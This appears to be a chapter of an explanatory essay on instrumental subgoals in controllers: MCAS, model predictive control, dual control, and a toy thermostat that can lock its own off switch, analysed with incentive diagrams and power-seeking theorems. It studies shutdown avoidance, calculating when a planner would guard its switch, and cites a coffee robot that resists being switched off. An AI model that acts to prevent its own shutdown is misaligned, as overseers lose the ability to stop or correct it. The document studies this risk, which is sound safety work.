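On 29 October 2018, the left sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 read about 21° too high. The reading stayed above the threshold although the aircraft was not close to stalling, so MCAS kept repeating its command. The pilots countered it more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, another false reading set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, which crashed, killing 157 people.

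The rule did not represent the pilots' intentions or predict that their corrections would interfere with it. It used their trim switches only as a signal to stop the current movement and wait five seconds. To someone watching only the stabiliser, this would still look like a struggle, because the pilots raised the nose and the system then pushed it down again. If the pilots reversed only 2° of each 2.5° movement, four repetitions would leave the stabiliser 2° further towards nose-down than at the start.

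The flight records fit this account. On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, the same sensor fault set off MCAS, and the crew used two cutout switches to disconnect the motor that moved the stabiliser. They trimmed by hand and landed safely. The Ethiopian crew also used the cutout switches at first. Ethiopia's accident investigators wrote in their 2019 preliminary report that MCAS then issued a third nose-down command and the stabiliser did not move. MCAS issued the same command as before, just as the PID controller kept commanding heat after the breaker had tripped. But the crew could not move the stabiliser by hand, probably because of the heavy air loads at high speed. Electric trim later worked again, and about five seconds after the pilots last used it, MCAS lowered the nose once more.

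The evidence that MCAS had no subgoal of staying connected is its design, which included nothing that could form one. Its failure to interfere with the cutout switches doesn't prove this by itself, because it had no way to operate them. A planner with the same single actuator might also have left them alone.

The designers did build in one form of resistance to the pilots. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the control column stopped automatic nose-down trim. Boeing disabled this cutoff while MCAS was active, because MCAS was meant to work in manoeuvres where the pilot would already be pulling back. MCAS could override the pilot's pull because Boeing's engineers had designed it to, for a situation very different from a faulty sensor at low altitude.

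By the standard of step 4, MCAS should be no more capable of seeking power than a thermostat. It had one actuator, no world model and no search. But it could change the flight path of an airliner, and we can explain how it killed people without supposing that it wanted control. In its 2019 final report on the Lion Air crash, Indonesia's transport safety committee, the KNKT, listed the reliance on a single sensor and mistaken assumptions about how pilots would respond among the contributing factors.

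The repair was also a change to the rule. The revised MCAS compares the readings from both sensors and does not activate if they differ too much. It issues only one command each time the angle becomes too high, and it cannot move the stabiliser further than the pilots can counteract with the control column.

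## Predictive controllers with one actuator

Neither the tortoise nor MCAS could plan, so neither shows what a system with so few actuators would do if it could. Model predictive control (MPC) supplies that case. An MPC controller may have a single heater as its actuator, but it chooses each command by predicting and comparing the results of many possible sequences of commands. It works as follows:

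1. Measure the present state, and use a model to predict what would follow from a sequence of commands, up to some horizon.
2. Search for the sequence with the lowest predicted cost.
3. Apply the first command of that sequence and discard the rest.
4. At the next time step, measure the state again and start over.

If x is the state and u the command, the prediction and the search together amount to choosing u(0), …, u(N−1) to minimise

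c(x(0), u(0)) + … + c(x(N−1), u(N−1)), where x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k))

An engineer supplies the cost c, which may include the heating bill and a penalty for discomfort. The function f is a world model in the sense the thermostat argument requires, because it gives the results of commands the controller may never issue. f would include the room's rate of heat loss, which the integral term of the PID loop does not.

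Planning lets a controller choose among far more sequences of commands without adding to its action space. *Input Convex Encoder-Only Transformer for Computationally Efficient Model Predictive Control* (2026) evaluates building controllers that issue a command every 15 minutes and plan one to eight hours ahead. An on/off heater has only two possible commands at each step, but an eight-hour plan has 32 steps, so there are 2^32, or about 4.3 billion, possible sequences. Optimisation algorithms can find a good one without listing them all.

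### Heating before a price peak

Suppose a room will need 3 kWh of heat during an evening peak, when electricity costs 40 cents/kWh. In the afternoon it costs 10 cents/kWh. The heater can store heat in the walls and floor in the afternoon, but a quarter of it leaks away before the peak.

A plain thermostat stores no heat in the afternoon, because the air is already at the setpoint. It uses all 3 kWh during the peak, which costs 120 cents. A planner compares this with heating early. Using 4 kWh in the afternoon costs 40 cents, and after 1 kWh leaks away, the remaining 3 kWh cover the peak. Each remaining kilowatt-hour costs 10/0.75, or about 13 cents, compared with 40 cents at the peak.

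Storing heat is an instrumental subgoal. The planner warms the walls only because doing so lowers the later bill, and the cost function doesn't reward warm walls themselves. It does this with the same heater that the thermostat has.

The planner finds this plan only if its horizon reaches the peak while electricity is still cheap. Otherwise, it would predict that buying the 4 kWh would cost 40 cents and bring no benefit. It would then buy none of it at the low price and pay 120 cents, like the thermostat.

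Repeating the calculation helps when the model is wrong. Suppose that half of the stored heat leaks away instead of a quarter, so only 2 of the 4 stored kWh remain when the peak begins. The planner measures the shortfall and buys another kilowatt-hour for 40 cents, bringing the total cost to 80 cents. With an accurate model, it would have bought 6 kWh early for 60 cents.

An installer could achieve the original saving with a timer that turns the heater on every afternoon. The timer would be a built-in means, like the tortoise's attraction to the lamp in its hutch. If the electricity company moved the cheap hours to the morning, the timer would keep heating in the afternoon, whereas a planner given the new prices would compute a new schedule. The planner would also stop storing heat if more than three quarters of it leaked away, since each remaining kilowatt-hour would then cost more than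 40 cents.

The planner's goal includes the bill and the thermostat's does not, so the difference in their behaviour might come from the goal and not from planning. But planning can produce the same subgoal even when both goals include only temperature. The room with the PID controller has a 2 kW heater and loses 0.1 kW for every degree it is warmer than the outside air. At −5 °C outside, it needs 2.5 kW to stay at 20 °C. The PID controller holds the room at 20 °C until the cold arrives, and then the room cools towards 15 °C with the heater at full power.

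A planner with a weather forecast would heat the room slightly above 20 °C before cold weather arrives. If it minimizes the total squared temperature error, a 0.1 °C overshoot adds very little, while the stored heat reduces a later error of several degrees. The setpoint and heater are unchanged, so the difference in behavior here comes from the planning and the forecast.

### Predictive control in buildings

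A field study of a heat-pump water heater resembles the cold-weather example. The heat pump moves heat from the surrounding air into the tank, and delivers two to five units of heat for each unit of electricity. Most American models also have an electric heating element for large draws of hot water, and the element usually needs a 240-volt circuit. Models without the element can use an ordinary 120-volt outlet, but they reheat slowly after the hot water runs out.

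Reyes Premer, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Model predictive control lowers barriers to adoption of heat-pump water heaters*, used a model predictive controller to run a 120-volt water heater in an occupied house. The controller forecast hot-water use over the next 24 hours, predicted the water temperature with a model of the tank, and heated the tank before large draws. It acted only by changing the heater's setpoint through the manufacturer's software interface, so it was in effect a planner operating a setpoint controller.

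The planner-controlled heater's energy costs were on average 23% lower than those of a 240-volt heat-pump model with standard controls when electricity had fixed peak and off-peak prices, and 28% lower when the price changed hourly. It also used 37% less energy than a 120-volt heater that keeps its water at 60 °C all the time, an increasingly common way to avoid running out of hot water. Constant high heat is a built-in preparation for large draws, whereas the planner prepared for them only when its forecast gave a reason to.

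The engineers had foreseen pre-heating and designed the system to allow it, but they did not have to specify when the heater should pre-heat or by how much. The optimiser calculated both from the forecast and the prices, so each schedule was a means that the system found by planning.

Existing commercial schemes for shifting demand do not use that calculation. They raise water heaters' setpoints in off-peak hours and lower them at the peak, following the electricity company's schedule or signals, and do not automatically account for when the household uses hot water. Reyes Premer and colleagues cite a study of 191 customers in which about 40% reported running out of hot water, although 80% were satisfied overall.

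One house is a small sample, but *EcoNet* (Boik, Esterhuysen and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of field demonstrations in 24 residential and 80 commercial buildings, where cost savings averaged 16% and 13% respectively. The review covers reinforcement learning as well as MPC, so these averages do not isolate the effect of planning with a model. The commercial figure may also be too high, if the title of *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings* (2026) is right (HVAC stands for heating, ventilation and air conditioning). Even if the true savings are smaller, a controller that obtains them by shifting demand must store heat in advance.

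Boik and colleagues write that MPC is not used more widely partly because it needs a reasonably accurate model. Such a model is not always available, and it goes out of date when someone replaces a device or changes how a building operates.

### Probing an uncertain process

A controller without an accurate model can sometimes improve its model by acting. In 1960, the control theorist A. A. Feldbaum introduced dual control, in which each command both moves the process and produces evidence about how the process works. An optimal controller therefore sometimes probes the process, issuing a command that is not the best one for the moment because the response will help it choose later commands. As Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021) explain in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, Feldbaum balanced probing against caution, which keeps the process stable while the controller is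 still uncertain. Machine learning researchers call a similar trade-off exploration versus exploitation.

A two-step example is enough to show why probing can be worthwhile. Let the state change according to

x(t+1) = x(t) + b·u(t)

The state x starts at 1 and the target is 0. The constant b is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the controller has no other information about it. The controller can measure x exactly. The cost is the sum of the two squared errors, x(1)² + x(2)². The case b = −1 is like the heater that Kenton and colleagues imagined altering so that it cools the room.

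A controller that looks one step ahead minimises the expected value of x(1)², which is

½(1 + u)² + ½(1 − u)² = 1 + u²

This is smallest when u = 0, so the controller does nothing. The problem at the second step is identical, so it again does nothing. The state stays at 1, and the total cost is 2.

A controller that probes with u = 0.1 sees the state move to 1.1 or 0.9, which reveals b. Its second command can then bring the state exactly to the target:

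| b | State after the probe | Second command | Final state | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1.1 | −1.1 | 0 | 1.21 |
| −1 | 0.9 | +0.9 | 0 | 0.81 |

The expected cost is the average of 1.21 and 0.81, which is 1.01. The probe adds 0.01 to the expected cost of the first step and eliminates the cost of the second.

A longer horizon alone would not be enough to find this. Suppose a controller optimizes over both steps but has to fix both commands in advance. Its expected cost is 1 + u(0)² + 1 + (u(0) + u(1))², which is smallest when both commands are zero, so the minimum is again 2. To account for the benefit of probing, the planner's model has to include that it will measure x(1), learn from the result, and choose its second command accordingly.

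Without noise, a smaller nonzero probe always has a lower cost. Measurement errors limit how small the probe can usefully be. If the reading of x(1) could be wrong by up to 0.2 in either direction, a probe of 0.1 might leave both values of b possible. A probe slightly larger than 0.2 would always determine b, at an expected cost of just over 1.04.

Knowing b is also an instrumental subgoal. A controller that has learned b can reach any target at the second step, so a small enough probe helps with every target except 1, where the state already is. This resembles Bostrom's convergent values, although here the goals are only positions on a line.

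*On Minimax Optimal Dual Control for Fully Actuated Systems* (Rantzer, 2025) solves a harder problem of this type, in which the sign of the controller's effect is unknown and the controller has to guard against the worst possible disturbances. When the data are strong enough relative to the current deviation, the controller acts on its best estimate. Otherwise it adds a random component to the command. With no data, the random command averages zero but is typically as large as the deviation it might have to correct, because a disturbance could easily mask a command of only 0.1.

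He also points out that if deviations grow on their own, no linear controller with fixed settings, such as a PID controller with fixed gains, can stabilise the system for both signs. Any setting that pushes the state back when the sign is positive pushes it further away when the sign is negative.

In a later simulation with a single input, Rantzer (*Minimax optimal dual control*, 2026) started an unstable system close to a direction in which deviations die out. The controller did nothing for three time steps, because exploring was not yet worthwhile there. It then randomised its input for one step and quickly learned how that input affected the system. Once it has enough data, the controller stops randomising and treats its estimate as correct.

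### When probing gains little

Probing adds nothing if a controller's ordinary commands already provide the information. In the two-step example, if the probability that b is +1 rises from a half to three quarters, the expected cost of the first step becomes 1 + u + u², which is smallest at u = −0.5. A controller that looks one step ahead issues this command to reduce the immediate error. It learns b from the response, so its second command brings the state to the target. The total expected cost is 0.75, and no deliberate probe could lower it.

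Paulen and Fikar (2019), in *Dual-control based approach to batch process operation under uncertainty*, found much the same in a simulated industrial process. The task was to filter a solution through a membrane until two dissolved substances reached set concentrations, in as little time as possible. A controller with the true parameters took 9.25 hours. One that updated its estimates but never probed took 9.27 hours, 72 seconds longer. A dual controller practically matched the optimum but needed minutes of computation to plan its probe. Paulen and Fikar concluded that for this plant a dual controller "would not be essential". The best way to begin the batch was to add no water, which also gave the most informative measurements of one important parameter.

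A controller that never probes often works by certainty equivalence, which means treating its best estimate as if it were the truth. This can work badly when the uncertainty concerns the effect of its own commands. With the three-quarters probability, the average value of b is 0.5, so a certainty-equivalent controller would issue u = −2 to reach the target at once. The state would instead land on −1 or 3, and the expected cost would be 3, compared with 2 for doing nothing. This controller lacks Feldbaum's caution, which the one-step controller that chose −0.5 had.

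In linear-quadratic-Gaussian problems, however, certainty equivalence is optimal and probing has no benefit. These problems have a known linear model, a cost that is quadratic in the state and the command, and Gaussian (bell-curve) noise whose size does not depend on what the controller does. Only the value of the state is uncertain.

Corva (2026), in *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference*, gives a small example. A controller's estimate of a state has a variance of 2 before the next measurement, and the sensor's noise has a variance of 1. After the measurement, the variance of the estimate is

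2 × 1 / (2 + 1) = 2/3

The command does not appear in this calculation, so the controller's uncertainty is the same whether the command moves the state by 0 or by 2. No command reduces that uncertainty more than another.

Corva then lets the noise grow with distance, with variance 1 + x². If the controller stays at 0, the noise variance is still 1. If it moves to 2, the noise variance rises to 5, and the variance of the estimate after the measurement is 10/7, more than twice its value at 0. The command now affects how much the controller can learn from the measurement.

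In 1974, Yaakov Bar-Shalom and Edison Tse argued that, for problems with linear dynamics and a quadratic cost, certainty equivalence is optimal if and only if past commands have no effect on the remaining uncertainty about the state. As Corva recounts, Derpich and Yüksel later found an error in the "only if" half and gave a counterexample in which commands affect the uncertainty but a certainty-equivalent controller is still optimal.

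Information has no value to a controller that can't use it. *Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem* (Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson, 2026) studies a controller that observes an unknown number θ multiplied by its command, plus noise. A command of 0 reveals nothing about θ, and larger commands reveal more. The paper shows that certainty equivalence can still be optimal at a given step if the expected future cost is the same whatever the controller learns.

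For example, suppose the future cost is θ². If the controller's estimate has mean m and variance P, the expected cost is m² + P. A measurement that lowers P raises m² by the same amount on average, so the sum does not change. Measuring gives the controller a more precise estimate of the cost but no way to lower it.

Probing can make a large difference in problems that fall between those where it is worthless and those where it is unnecessary. *Performance Gaps Between Open-Loop, Certainty-Equivalent, and Optimal Control Under Action-Dependent Observations* (Maynard-Zhang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) considers a sensor whose signal is proportional to the command, as if the command also powered the sensor. When a certainty-equivalent controller estimates that the state is close to zero, it issues a small command and gets a weak signal, which provides little information for correcting the estimate.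 It can end up performing hardly better than a controller that fixes all its commands in advance.

One policy usually follows certainty equivalence, but adds a probe when the estimate is near zero, the uncertainty is near its maximum, and enough time has passed since the last probe. Whether this helps depends on q, which measures how informative certainty-equivalent commands are. When q is very small, no policy can save more than a fixed total amount compared with commands chosen in advance, however long the process runs.

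Their formulas give thresholds for larger values of q. Suppose that 90% of a deviation survives each time step without control, and 50% survives with ideal control. The saving from probing then grows in proportion to the length of the run once q exceeds about 0.13, whereas the total saving from certainty equivalence stays bounded while q is below 0.75. When q is above about 3.3, certainty equivalence also gives a growing saving if its initial estimate is not exactly zero. In simulations, Maynard-Zhang and colleagues found that the two policies performed about equally well when q was large.

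Whether a planner probes therefore depends on its problem as well as its abilities. A controller that never probes may be planning well but have nothing useful to learn.

### What a single heater can secure

Having few actuators does not rule out instrumental subgoals. With a suitable model and search, even a controller with one actuator can plan to store heat or learn the sign of b. Having one actuator limits its subgoals to quantities that the model represents and the actuator affects.

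The water heater of Reyes Premer and colleagues illustrates both conditions. Its model represents the tank's temperature, which the planner can change, so a hot tank can become a subgoal. The planner also forecasts when people will use hot water, but it bases the forecast on past use and treats it as given. It can prepare for a shower, but it would never plan to make somebody shower later. The model does not include an off switch.

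Including an off switch in the model could change the planner's behavior, even if no command could affect the switch. In the earlier example, the room needs 3 kWh during the evening peak. If the planner predicts that somebody will switch the heater off for those hours, and its cost function still counts the temperature while the heater is off, it would buy the same 4 kWh in the afternoon. That would store enough heat to keep the room warm through the switch-off, which the planner could not prevent.

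A controller with only a heater could protect its own power supply in one narrow respect. If its model predicted that running the heater at 2 kW while somebody was cooking would trip the breaker, the planner might heat the room earlier or use less power during the cooking, because it could not hold the temperature without electricity. But it would need another action to reset a tripped breaker or to stop somebody from turning the heater off at the switch.

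## A thermostat given one more action

A small decision problem shows what changes when a controller with only a heater gains a single command that protects its own switch.

The controller scores 1 for each hour the room is in band, meaning close enough to 20 °C, and it runs for at most 100 hours. At the start of each hour there is a 2% chance somebody switches it off for good. If it is still on, it issues one command for that hour. "Heat" keeps the room in band, and "idle" lets it go cold. The room holds no heat from one hour to the next, so the controller can't store heat in advance.

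### Two commands

With only these two commands, the best policy is to heat every hour. The controller is still on in hour t with probability 0.98^t, so over N hours the expected number of good hours is

0.98 + 0.98² + … + 0.98^N = 49 × (1 − 0.98^N)

For N = 100 this comes to 42.5. If nobody ever touched the switch, the same policy would score 100, so the switch lowers its score by 57.5 hours on average.

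A perfect planner could work all of this out and would still do nothing about it. Neither command changes the 2% risk, so the risk is the same under every policy and does not affect which one the planner chooses. The planner heats every hour, just as a simple thermostat would, and an observer could not tell the two devices apart.

### A third command

Now add the command "guard the switch", which might run a motor that slides a lock over it. Guarding takes up a whole hour, during which the room is cold and the controller scores nothing. After that, nobody can switch it off. If the controller guards in the first hour, it has to survive that hour's risk and then has 99 good hours:

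0.98 × 99 = 97.0

The planner should also guard at once. Waiting until the second hour would give 0.98 + 0.98² × 98 = 95.1.

The goal is still only a warm room. Keeping the switch on is an instrumental subgoal, which the planner finds by comparing the two totals. Whether it finds it depends on how many hours it counts, because guarding first is worth 0.98 × (N − 1) over a horizon of N hours:

| Horizon in hours | Heat every hour | Guard first, then heat |
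|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0 |
| 10 | 8.96 | 8.82 |
| 11 | 9.76 | 9.80 |
| 100 | 42.5 | 97.0 |

Guarding the switch gives up one hour of reward, so it is worthwhile only if it prevents an average loss of more than one hour of later reward. At a risk of 2% an hour, an unguarded controller loses an average of 0.85 good hours over the next nine hours and 1.04 over the next ten. Guarding is therefore worthwhile from a horizon of 11 hours, one to guard and ten to benefit. If the risk were 0.1% an hour, the horizon would have to be at least 46 hours.

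The threshold matters for the predictive controllers described earlier, which make a new plan at every step. Suppose one of them plans 10 hours ahead and runs for 100. Each hour, until somebody switches it off, it correctly calculates that guarding isn't worthwhile over the next 10 hours and heats instead. Its expected score is 42.5. A controller that plans 11 hours ahead guards in the first hour, and its expected score is 97.0.

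A discount has a similar effect to a cut-off. Suppose each hour counts γ times as much as the hour before it, and the controller runs indefinitely. Once it has survived the current hour's risk, heating forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.98γ), while guarding and then heating is worth γ/(1 − γ). Guarding is better if γ is above about 0.876.

### Controllers that leave the guard alone

An optimiser with a horizon of one hour never guards, because heating scores 1 this hour and guarding scores 0. It may have an accurate model of the lock and predict that guarding would end the risk, but the benefit comes in later hours, which it does not count.

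A fixed thermostat doesn't guard either. If an electrician connected the lock's motor to a spare terminal, the thermostat's action space would contain three commands. But its rule would still map a cold room to "heat" and a warm one to "idle". No temperature would lead to "guard", so its expected score would stay at 42.5.

A planner may fail in the same way if its model omits the switch. It would predict that guarding loses an hour of warmth and achieves nothing, so it would never guard, even with a horizon of 100 hours.

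Whether a planner guards its switch also depends on its goal. Suppose a controller loses points for every kilowatt-hour that it and the heater use, and its own electronics draw 5 watts while it is on. It never turns the heater on. Without a guard, it is on for 42.5 hours on average and uses 0.21 kWh. Guarding the switch would raise those averages to 98 hours and 0.49 kWh, even if the lock's motor needed no electricity. The controller therefore does better by leaving the switch unguarded, although it has the same three commands, accurate model and 100-hour horizon as the planner that guards. If it could switch itself off, it would do so in the first hour.

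### Instrumental control incentives

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, developed a method for finding possible subgoals from a causal influence diagram. The diagram contains the agent's decision D, its utility U and the other variables in the problem, with an arrow from each variable to the ones it directly affects. In one of their examples, a program recommends posts to a user and earns utility from clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, which affect what the user clicks on.

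An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if its decision could make a difference to its utility by way of X. To define this precisely, let X_d be the value that X would have if the agent decided on d. Let U(X_d) be the utility if X had that value while the agent otherwise kept to its optimal policy. The incentive exists if, under every optimal policy,

E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U]

(The full definition also conditions on what the agent observes before deciding.) A diagram admits such an incentive on X if and only if it has a directed path from D through X to U.

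In the recommender's diagram, a path runs from posts through opinions to clicks, so the program may have an incentive to change people's opinions. Everitt and colleagues suggest removing that path by rewarding the program for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts, instead of actual clicks.

Their results apply to problems with a single decision, while the room controller makes up to 100. They point out that choosing a policy can count as the single decision. For the room, D is therefore the complete rule for issuing commands, which the controller chooses before the first hour, and X is the state of the switch in every hour.

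With two commands, the policy affects the heating, and the heating affects the score. The switch also affects the score, but there is no arrow from the policy to the switch. The controller therefore has no instrumental control incentive on the switch, whatever the numbers in the problem are. The guard command adds that arrow, which creates a path from the policy through the switch to the score.

Everitt and colleagues distinguish this incentive from the value of control, an older idea. A variable has value of control if the agent would benefit from setting it, whether or not the agent's actions can affect it. In the version with two commands, the switch's value of control is 57.5 hours (100 minus 42.5). The distinction separates step 2 of the thermostat argument, that a safe switch would help the thermostat, from step 4, that the thermostat's commands do not reach the switch.

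The diagram also shows why the one-hour optimiser gains nothing from guarding the switch. Guarding in this hour protects the switch only in later hours, but the optimiser's utility depends only on this hour, so for this controller the path has no link from the switch to the utility.

A path permits an incentive but does not guarantee one. If the 2% risk fell to zero, the diagram could keep all its arrows, but guarding would no longer change how long the controller stayed on, so it would have no incentive on the switch. Under Everitt and colleagues' theorem, any diagram with a path has an incentive for some set of numbers, but not necessarily for all of them.

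Even an actual incentive may not lead the controller to guard its switch. With a 10-hour horizon, the optimal policy is to heat every hour, for an expected 8.96 good hours. If the controller could have the protected switch without giving up an hour, the expected number would be 9.80. Because the two numbers differ, there is an incentive by the definition, but it is too weak to make up for the hour lost to guarding. The diagram is the same for horizons of 10 and 11 hours, and Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not help compare the strength of incentives.

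The definition requires only that the two expectations differ, regardless of which is larger. The energy-saving controller therefore also has an instrumental control incentive on the switch, although protecting the switch would make it worse off.

Side effects do not count as incentives. If heating dries the air, every optimal policy dries the air, but there is no incentive to control humidity unless humidity affects the score.

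*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) examines the related question of what an agent intends. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its action if another action would have been just as good, had that action guaranteed the same outcome. In one example, a robot that fetches coffee intentionally acquires beans, operates the espresso machine and resists being switched off, because it would skip any of these steps if the step's result were guaranteed without it.

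The planner with a 100-hour horizon intends to keep its switch on in this sense. If the switch were just as safe without the guard, heating from the first hour would score 98 instead of 97.0, and the planner would have no reason to guard. The 10-hour planner heats every hour and does not intend this. Ward and colleagues prove that intention has the same graphical test as an instrumental control incentive, so the path exists for both planners.

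They also give a version of the definition that relies only on behaviour. An experimenter fixes the outcome and observes whether the agent acts differently. If somebody permanently sealed the switch in the room and gave the planner an updated model, the planner would stop guarding. A thermostat that an installer had programmed to guard in its first hour would still do so with the switch sealed. Like moving the tortoise's charger away from the lamp, this test distinguishes a means that a planner found from one that was built in.

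In Ward and colleagues' framework, a diagram can describe either the world or the agent's beliefs about it. For the planner whose model omits the switch, the path appears in the diagram of the world but not in the diagram of the planner's beliefs, so the planner cannot intend to protect the switch.

### What most goals would favour

All these calculations assume a known goal. The theorem of Turner and colleagues addresses the case in which the goal could be almost anything. Written out in full, their measure of the power of a state s is

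POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

The reward function R assigns a reward to every state. V* is the discounted total reward that the best policy for R would collect starting from s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the present state, because the agent can no longer change it. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step, and E averages over a range of reward functions.

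Their theory covers processes without a time limit, so the model of the room has to run forever. The model has five states: on with a warm room, on with a cold room, guarded with a warm room, guarded with a cold room, and off. As γ approaches 1, only the long-run average reward matters, and that depends on which states the controller ends up in.

Without the guard command, somebody eventually switches the controller off, whatever it does. With independent random rewards between 0 and 1, the off state has a power of 1/2, like any state the controller can't leave. Being on also has a power of 1/2, because the controller always ends up off. With the guard command, the controller can choose to end up guarded and warm, guarded and cold, or off. The power of being on and unguarded rises to 3/4, the average value of the highest of three random rewards.

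The theorem depends on a symmetry condition between two sets of long-run outcomes that an agent can reach. If relabelling the states turns the smaller set into part of the larger one, and neither set overlaps with the remaining outcomes, most reward functions favour ending up in the larger set.

"Most" refers to a count of the ways to rearrange a reward function's rewards among the states. By the theorem, at least as many of these arrangements favour the larger set as favour the smaller one, whatever the reward function. For the room, five different rewards can go to the five states in 120 ways. In 40 of these, "off" has the highest reward of the three long-run outcomes. In the other 80, one of the guarded states does, and the best policy is to guard.

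The room with the guard command meets the condition if the controller has already survived the current hour's risk. Swapping the labels "off" and "guarded and warm" turns the single outcome in which the controller is off into one of the guarded outcomes. The room without the guard command does not meet the condition in any useful way, because it has only one long-run outcome and so there is no larger set of outcomes for the controller to choose.

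The timing matters because the symmetry condition is strict. Before the first hour's risk, the best any plan can achieve is a 98% chance of being guarded and a 2% chance of being off, while never guarding leads to "off" for certain. No relabelling can turn a certain outcome into a 98% chance, so the condition fails. The conclusion still holds, since the 2% chance is the same for every policy and the same 80 arrangements favour guarding. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Turner and colleagues mention irregular randomness as an obstacle to applying their theorem, and hope for a version that requires only approximate symmetry.

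The room also shows that the action most goals favour can differ from the one that seeks more power. An action is defined as seeking more power than another if it leads, on average, to states with more power. Guarding leads to a state with a power of 2/3, because the controller can then choose only between a warm and a cold room. Heating leads to 0.98 × 3/4 + 0.02 × 1/2 = 0.745, because the controller will probably still be on and able to choose among all three outcomes. Heating therefore seeks more power than guarding, although guarding is best for two thirds of the arrangements.

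Turner and colleagues acknowledge that seeking power can be a detour. In their example, one action leads to a state with power 3/4 but is optimal with probability only 1/3, while the other leads to a state with power 2/3 and is optimal with probability 2/3. In the room, the oddity arises because the lock is permanent. If a guarded controller could still switch itself off, its power would be 3/4, and guarding would count as seeking slightly more power than heating.

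These figures assume a controller that always finds the best policy. An appendix to the paper drops that assumption and calculates power from the policy an agent would use for each reward function. A fixed thermostat uses the same policy for all of them and ends up off every time, so its power is 1/2 whether or not an electrician has connected the lock. Connecting the lock raises a perfect planner's power from 1/2 to 3/4. Turner later worked with retargetability, a weaker condition than optimality. Philosophers have questioned how far the theorems apply to real systems.

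Counting arrangements does not show which goals people will build into their controllers. Turner and colleagues point out that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, not an arbitrary one, but suspect that one without bad incentives may be hard to find. The energy-saving controller belongs to the one-third of arrangements in which "off" is best. Someone who already knows that a controller's goal is a warm room does not need the theorem, because they can settle the matter by comparing 97.0 with 42.5.

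### Number of commands and reach

The third command broadens the controller's action space only slightly by a standard measure, so the added breadth probably doesn't explain why the command matters.

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, wanted a measure of an agent's control that did not depend on a particular goal. They noted that players of the board game Othello do better on average when they have more moves available. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in an introduction also called *Empowerment*, give the example of a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even when they have no bottle to open.

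Simply counting actions isn't enough, because different actions can have the same result and the same action can have different results. Klyubin and colleagues therefore treat the agent's actions as messages and its later sensor readings as what the receiver gets. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel:

empowerment = max I(A; S)

Here A is a sequence of actions, S is the sensor reading after the last of them, and I is their mutual information, the number of bits of information the reading provides about the actions. The maximum is over all the ways of choosing actions at random. If the same actions always produce the same reading, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different readings the agent can bring about.

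Over T steps, empowerment cannot exceed T times the base-2 logarithm of the number of actions. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) gives this bound for a version of empowerment that counts everything along the way. For a single step, the limit is log₂ 2 = 1 bit with two commands and log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits with three. The guard command raises this limit by just over half a bit but more than doubles the expected number of good hours.

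Adding commands that affect nothing new can raise the ceiling on empowerment much further. A heater with 1,000 power settings has a ceiling of almost 10 bits, and its empowerment reaches that ceiling if the thermometer is good enough to distinguish all the results. But none of those settings affects the switch, so the expected number of good hours is still 42.5. The number of actuators is no better a guide, because Klyubin and colleagues let one variable stand for the combined state of several actuators. A heater and a lock motor can therefore count as a single actuator with three settings.

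Empowerment also does not measure how much the outcomes matter. A detonator and a thermostat both have an empowerment of 1 bit if each has two commands with certain and distinguishable results.

The controller's empowerment also depends on what it can sense. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026), a sensor picks out the parts of the future state that an agent seeks to control. If the room controller senses only the temperature at the end of the hour, guarding and idling both produce a cold room, so Klyubin and colleagues would treat them as one action. The controller's one-hour empowerment would then be 1 bit with or without the guard action.

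The advantage of guarding appears in the same thermometer over a longer period. Suppose that the reading comes at the end of hour 100. The controller can always make the room cold by idling in the last hour. It can make the room warm only if it is still on, which has some probability q. The capacity of such a channel is

log₂(1 + q × (1 − q)^((1 − q)/q))

Without a guard, q = 0.98^100 = 0.13, and the capacity is 0.07 bits. If the controller guards in the first hour, q = 0.98 and the capacity is 0.93 bits. The third command thus increases the controller's influence over the distant temperature about thirteenfold. It does not affect the temperature directly, but it acts on the switch, on which all the later commands depend.

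Salge and colleagues describe zero empowerment as equivalent to an agent's death, and infer that an agent that maximises empowerment has a natural aversion to dying. In the room, whether the controller protects itself depends on the details. If it senses the lock as well as the temperature, its one-hour empowerment is 1.58 bits before it guards the switch and 1 bit afterwards, because only the choice between heat and idle still makes a difference. A controller that moved to whichever state had the higher one-hour empowerment would therefore leave the switch exposed. Salge and colleagues warn that choices about how to apply the measure can affect its result.

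Turner and colleagues object to empowerment on similar grounds. Empowerment requires an arbitrary choice of horizon, and in one of their examples its value depends on whether the number of steps is even or odd, no matter how large that number is. They prefer their own measure because it accounts for the agent's discount rate, but that measure also depends on how somebody describes the room.

### Whether the interface decides the result

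Suppose the controller has a display that freezes on either "warm" or "cold" when somebody switches the controller off. If the model includes the display, there are two off states. A controller that always heats ends up with "warm" on the display, and one that always idles ends up with "cold". The controller can therefore choose among four long-run outcomes, two guarded and two off. The best of the four is a guarded state in exactly half of the arrangements of rewards, down from two-thirds when the model left out the display, although the lock, the heater and the risk are the same.

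Turner's blog post *MDPs are not subjective* responds to a more general form of this problem. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the kind of model the theorem uses, and it consists of states, actions and the probabilities of moving between states. A copy of the post, titled *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics*, attributes the objection to a reader called ofer. The example is a student who records every action in a blog that nobody reads. If the modeller counts the blog's contents as part of the state, two different histories can never lead to the same state. The states then form a tree with the same number of branches at every point, and every state has the same power.

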